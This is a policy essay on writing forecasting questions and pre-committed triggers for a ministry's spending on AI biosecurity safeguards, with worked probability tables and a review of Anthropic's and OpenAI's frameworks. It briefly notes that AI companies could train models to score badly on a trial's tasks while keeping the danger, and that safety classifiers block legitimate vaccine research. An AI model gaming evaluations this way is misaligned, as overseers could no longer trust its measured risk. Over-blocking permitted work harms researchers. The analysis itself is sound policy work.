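Suppose a ministry must decide by 31 March 2028 whether to fund the $5-billion-a-year safeguard from the earlier example in its next budget. An indicator that resolves in April 2028 can't affect that budget, however accurate it is. The question writer has to leave time before the deadline for people to analyse and publish the results. The paper on the first large laboratory trial came out six months after the last session. On that schedule, a new trial would have to finish by September 2027, unless the researchers agreed to report the main result before they wrote the paper.

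Evaluators can work much faster when they test only the model. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the group received OpenAI's new model on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It had found that one layer of the model's biological safeguards was weaker than in earlier models, and OpenAI supplied a corrected version. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. The finding was useful because OpenAI could still change the model.

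The ideal threshold is the result at which the decision would change. For a repeat of the laboratory trial, that is a success rate of about 27 percent with AI, based on the survey panel's figures, but the panel expected only 7 percent. A question with a 27 percent threshold would almost certainly resolve "no", and the ministry would do what it had already planned. A 1 percent threshold would be just as useless, since almost any trial would pass it.

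Moving the threshold to the point where forecasters give even odds makes the answer as uncertain as possible, but may also make it irrelevant to the decision. If the decisive result turns out to be nearly impossible, the writer should choose another indicator or look for a less burdensome action that a weaker result would justify.

An uplift threshold also needs a stated baseline. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which concerns help for novices beyond what 2021 tools could give them. The laboratory trial compared AI with the internet of 2025. A new model could meet OpenAI's threshold without adding anything to what older chatbots offer. The 2021 baseline is suitable for estimating the total risk AI has added, but it can't show whether restricting the newest model would help.

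Forecasters then estimate the harm under each possible answer. McCaslin and colleagues' question series on Metaculus is a good model. Forecasters there estimate the probability of the ultimate disaster and of four nearer-term indicators. For each indicator, they also give a conditional pair of forecasts for the disaster, one if the indicator resolves "yes" and another if it resolves "no". A ministry would need each of these forecasts both with and without the safeguard.

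Before anyone knows the answer, the ministry should write down what each result will trigger. Once the result is out, people who would have to pay for the safeguard will have a reason to find fault with the trial, and people who already wanted it will have a reason to overlook its faults. Each trigger should commit the ministry to a specific action, such as "The ministry will sign the contract within 30 days." "Ministers will consider further measures" is too weak, because ministers can always do that.

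The trigger should also specify how well the safeguard has to work. Otherwise a company could meet its commitment by installing a filter that doesn't work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends pairing each measure of risk with a measure of control. If the risk measure exceeds its threshold, the control measure must meet its own threshold, and if it can't, the company should pause.

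Finally, someone has to resolve the question. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy, proposes a "resolution council" to judge questions that no published source would settle. If a question triggers spending, the council's members should not work for an AI company or for the ministry that would have to pay.

### A worked set of three questions

The ministry could use the following draft criteria. A five-member council resolves all three questions and publishes its reasons, leaving out any detail that would help an attacker.

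- **Trial question.** Will AI at least double novices' success in a repeat of the laboratory trial? This resolves "yes" if at least 10 percent of the AI group complete all the core tasks and their success rate is at least twice the internet group's. Each group must have at least 200 people, chosen at random. The organisers use the first trial's harmless tasks, name the AI models before recruiting anyone, and give the council the main result by 31 January 2028.
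- **Precursor question.** Will investigators find a plot that depended on AI? This resolves "yes" if, during 2027, authorities stop at least one group or person who had taken a concrete step towards a biological or chemical attack, and the council finds that AI gave them help they could not otherwise have obtained. The named companies and police agencies report every suspected case by 15 January 2028, along with any change in their detection methods.
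- **Anchor question.** Will a deliberate biological or chemical attack between 1 April 2029 and 31 March 2030 kill at least 100,000 people or cause at least $1 trillion in damage? The criteria do not mention AI.

The trial question has two conditions because a ratio alone is unreliable when few people succeed. In a trial as small as the first one, with a 6.6 percent success rate in both groups, chance alone would produce a ratio of two or more about 17 percent of the time. With 200 people in each group and a 6 percent success rate, the probability of such a ratio falls to about 6 percent. Also requiring at least 10 percent of the AI group to succeed cuts the probability of a false positive to less than 1 percent. If AI tripled the success rate to 18 percent, the trial would still meet both conditions about 92 percent of the time. Such a trial would cost about $5 million if costs rose in proportion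 to the number of participants.

These percentages cover only errors due to chance. The trial could also mislead because it uses novices and a harmless virus. Suppose that the trial question resolves "yes" 70 percent of the time if the dangerous capability exists and 10 percent of the time if it doesn't. For the precursor question, the invented figures given earlier were 30 and 5 percent. Suppose also that the two questions' errors are independent and that the ministry starts with a 20 percent probability that the capability exists.

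The ministry could instead buy a lighter safeguard that costs $2 billion a year and removes one third of the risk. This is the best choice when the annual risk is between 0.6 and 0.9 percent. Above that range the full safeguard is better, and below it the ministry should buy neither.

| Trial | Precursor | Chance of this result | Probability that the capability exists | Annual attack risk | What the result triggers |
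|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 5% | 91% | 1.40% | Full safeguard |
| Yes | No | 17% | 56% | 0.98% | Full safeguard |
| No | Yes | 5% | 33% | 0.70% | Lighter safeguard |
| No | No | 73% | 6% | 0.37% | No new spending |

In practice the forecasting panel would estimate the attack risks directly, by answering the anchor question under each combination of results. The anchor will almost certainly resolve "no", and too late to affect the budget. We include it to give all the forecasters the same definite harm to estimate. Without it, one forecaster might have a poisoning in mind and another a pandemic.

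Either mixed result should also change what the ministry investigates next. If the trial is positive but nobody has found a plot, AI may be able to help attackers who have not yet tried, or the police may have missed a plot. If the trial is negative but a plot depended on AI, the plotters may have had skills that the novices lacked, so the ministry should pay for a trial with trained biologists.

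The trial question is worth $460 million for each year of protection. The precursor question would be worth $180 million on its own, but adding it to the trial question raises the total by only about $18 million. This is because the precursor question changes the decision only when its answer contradicts a negative trial result, and then only in favour of the cheaper safeguard. It still belongs in the set because the trial may finish late and because a real plot is evidence of intent, which the table holds constant.

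The ministry needs a separate rule for late trials. AI companies sometimes help pay for laboratory research on uplift, and if a missing result counted as a "no", a sponsor that expected an unwelcome result could gain from a delay. The ministry could say in advance that a missing result will trigger the lighter safeguard.

### Indicators that share a cause

Several indicators that resolve "yes" for the same reason may add little evidence beyond the first, so an official who counts each one as new evidence may overestimate the risk. Suppose four questions about four written biology tests all resolve "yes", and each has 70 percent sensitivity and specificity. If their errors were independent, the probability of the dangerous capability would rise from 20 to 88 percent. But a new model might pass all four tests because it was trained on a lot of textbook biology. If the tests always gave the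 same answer, the other three would add nothing to the first, and the probability would rise only to 37 percent. The ministry should buy the full safeguard at 88 percent but not at 37 percent.

Two indicators may agree because both respond to the danger, as the ministry wants, or because both respond to something else, which is a problem. The trial compares AI with internet searches, and the council would probably make a similar comparison when judging whether a plotter could have managed without AI. If search engines became less useful, AI would look more helpful in both comparisons, even if attackers were no more capable than before.

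Suppose that, when the dangerous capability is absent, a false "yes" from the trial raises the chance of a false "yes" on the precursor question from 5 to 30 percent, while the precursor question's overall false-alarm rate stays at 5 percent. Two positive answers would then imply a 64 percent probability of the capability, down from 91 percent. A "yes" on the precursor question with a "no" from the trial would become stronger evidence, because more of the precursor question's false alarms would coincide with the trial's. It would imply a probability of 53 percent, up from 33 percent, which is enough to justify the full safeguard.

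Forecasters should therefore estimate the harm for each combination of answers, instead of giving one estimate per indicator for someone else to multiply. Two yes-or-no indicators have four combinations, so a panel that considers each with and without the safeguard makes eight estimates. Five indicators would require 64 estimates, which is a good reason to keep the set small.

### How AI companies have acted on uncertain indicators

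AI companies have more experience than governments in tying safeguards to indicators. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), before deciding whether the model needed them. These protections included more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, as well as classifiers that block a narrow range of help with weapons.

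Anthropic's rules required it to upgrade its protections if a model reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below one. Uncertainty could therefore trigger the upgrade without proof of danger. Anthropic said Opus 4 had done so much better than its predecessor on important tests that the company "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a study in which participants spent up to two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who could use Opus 4 scored much higher than those with only the internet. An eight-person laboratory trial of an earlier model in 2024 had found no sign of uplift. Anthropic acted on written evidence such as the planning study without waiting for a larger laboratory trial.

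Anthropic could act at once because it had started building the protections before the release. It had concluded that its previous model did not need them but that a later one might. In the five-year example, the same kind of preparation gave the government an extra year of protection.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats the new model as "High" for biology and chemistry, while stating that OpenAI lacks definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. An OpenAI employee, quoted by Fortune (2025), said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards. OpenAI, too, had prepared in advance, after predicting that upcoming models would reach this level.

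Precautionary classifications are awkward for forecasters because a question about whether OpenAI will report a "High" model could resolve "yes" whether the model is dangerous or the company is only being careful. Question writers should state whether "treated as High" counts. OpenAI has continued to classify new models this way. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports a "High" biological and chemical rating for both models that the company released in November.

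The precaution is much easier to check when testers can run the whole test, as they can in computer security. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September, less than a month later, the company had run more tests, and its *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold. In biology, Anthropic (2026) was still describing a "zone of ambiguity" nine months after it released Opus 4. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high.

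#### The current frameworks

Both companies still link capability thresholds to safeguards. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement links to the April 2025 version of its framework, which requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm from highly capable models. However, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections.

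Anthropic has changed its policy more. When it released Opus 4, Anthropic tied each threshold to safeguards intended to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that this commitment applies whatever competitors do.

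For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, Anthropic will extend the same kind of protection to more uses. It recommends that the industry also make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers would gain little, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone. It argues that a company that paused while its rivals continued might leave the world less safe. That may be true, but the lack of a promise weakens the trigger, because a "yes" on the more serious threshold now commits Anthropic to less than it recommends.

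A ministry should not let a question about biological risk resolve solely on Anthropic's judgement. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and its chief executive and a designated officer normally decide whether the report's assessment is adequate. Its policy requires outside review only when a report both covers models that cross the separate threshold for automating AI research and omits important information, although Anthropic's oversight trust can request a review at any time.

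### The evidence dilemma

The companies' choice is an example of what the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma". AI advances quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is hard to interpret. The 2026 edition warns that policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

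For biological weapons, laboratory trials cause part of the delay. As Anthropic complains, newer models come out before the trials finish. An attack would be the most conclusive evidence, so a policymaker who insists on certainty has in effect chosen to wait for an attack to settle the question.

Acting early is easiest to defend when the safeguard is cheap and reversible. Anthropic reports that the ASL-3 protections were feasible at reasonable cost, and it reserved the right to remove them if it later concluded that Opus 4 didn't need them. In the five-year example, being able to remove the safeguard after two years lowered the probability needed to justify it from 37.5 to 23 percent.

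"We cannot rule it out" is too vague to trigger a more expensive measure. One evaluator might say it about a 5 percent probability and another about 50 percent. In the safeguard example, a 50 percent probability would justify spending $5 billion a year, but 5 percent would not justify any spending. A company or ministry that intends to act on uncertainty should therefore state the probability at which it will act, even if it needs a panel of forecasters to estimate the actual probability.

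### Objections

Scientists who study dangerous diseases would suffer much of the harm from a false alarm. Anthropic admits that its classifiers may sometimes block legitimate requests, and vaccine researchers whose questions resemble an attacker's are likely to be blocked most often. If the full safeguard were the ministry's only option in the worked example, and it also delayed research worth $2 billion a year, the ministry would need a 62.5 percent probability of the dangerous capability to justify it. A positive trial alone gives 64 percent, so the trial question's value would fall from $0.46 billion a year to about $0.02 billion. If the ministry could also choose the lighter safeguard, and that delayed no research, it would do so after a positive trial, and the trial question would still be worth about $0.34 billion a year.

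The ministry could also reduce the cost of the full safeguard by exempting vetted researchers. If exemptions saved half of the lost research at no extra cost, the trial question would be worth about $0.24 billion even without the lighter option. Anthropic already exempts some trusted users from its classifiers, and OpenAI announced a programme for trusted developers of biological defences in May 2026. But vetting takes time, and a scientist at a small university may find it harder to qualify than one at a large company. NTI's *Risky Business* praises OpenAI's precautionary classification but also asks how the company will give qualified researchers access while keeping strong security. A ministry should ask for figures on blocked research before it sets the trigger, and include them in the safeguard's cost.

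Another worry is that companies will redefine a threshold when a model approaches or crosses it. Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May 2026 and its threshold for automated AI research more than once this year. Such revisions can make a threshold stricter. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, described the danger from new weapons as damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The current policy also counts damage comparable to that of COVID-19, so the threshold now covers less severe damage.

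A company may have good reason to change a threshold, since a test may become too easy or turn out to measure the wrong thing. Anthropic publishes a log of its changes and usually explains them. Stelling and colleagues point out that without such a log, outsiders cannot easily tell a justified change from a weaker commitment. A question writer can keep these changes from affecting a forecast by copying the threshold's full definition, with its date, into the question's criteria. The council then applies the old wording until the question resolves, and any new wording gets a new question. This preserves the forecasters' record and the original trigger, but it cannot make a company keep to its own policy.

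A conditional forecast need not describe cause and effect, since forecasters may treat a positive trial as a sign of wider progress in AI. This is not a serious problem for a ministry deciding whether to buy protection, because the risk is higher whatever the reason. But it would be a mistake for the ministry to try to lower the risk by lowering the trial's result, because AI companies could train their models to do badly on the trial's particular tasks and leave much of the danger in place.

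Forecasters need to estimate the safeguard's causal effect. If they only compare countries with and without DNA screening, they might credit the screening with benefits that come from better policing. They should instead estimate how many routes to an attack the safeguard would close, and how many attackers would find another route. They also need to assume the same conditions as each other. *AI safety forecasting questions* warns that people who each assume a typical future may be assuming different ones. Asking for an average over all possible futures avoids this but makes the question harder to answer.

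The most damaging objection is that an early indicator may change nothing because nobody has agreed to act on it. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to respond, but it now says this mostly did not happen. Its uncertainty about whether models had passed the thresholds weakened the case for collective action, and governments were more interested in competitiveness and growth.

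Company frameworks give outsiders little to rely on either. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34 percent. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and none scored above 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept. They assessed written commitments, so a company might behave better or worse than its score suggests. The study also predates Anthropic's current policy.

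Legal penalties may not solve this. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large AI company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. That fine is small compared with the cost of delaying an important model, and it gives companies an incentive to avoid precise promises. A law that specified the trigger itself would remove that incentive, but legislators would have to update it as the tests changed.

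A ministry can do more to bind itself. It could ask the legislature in 2027 to approve the money for release if the council reports a "yes", so that ministers would need a new vote to stop the safeguard rather than to start it. It could also sign a contract with the suppliers that takes effect on the same condition and includes a cancellation fee. A later government could still cancel, but it would have to do so openly and pay the fee.
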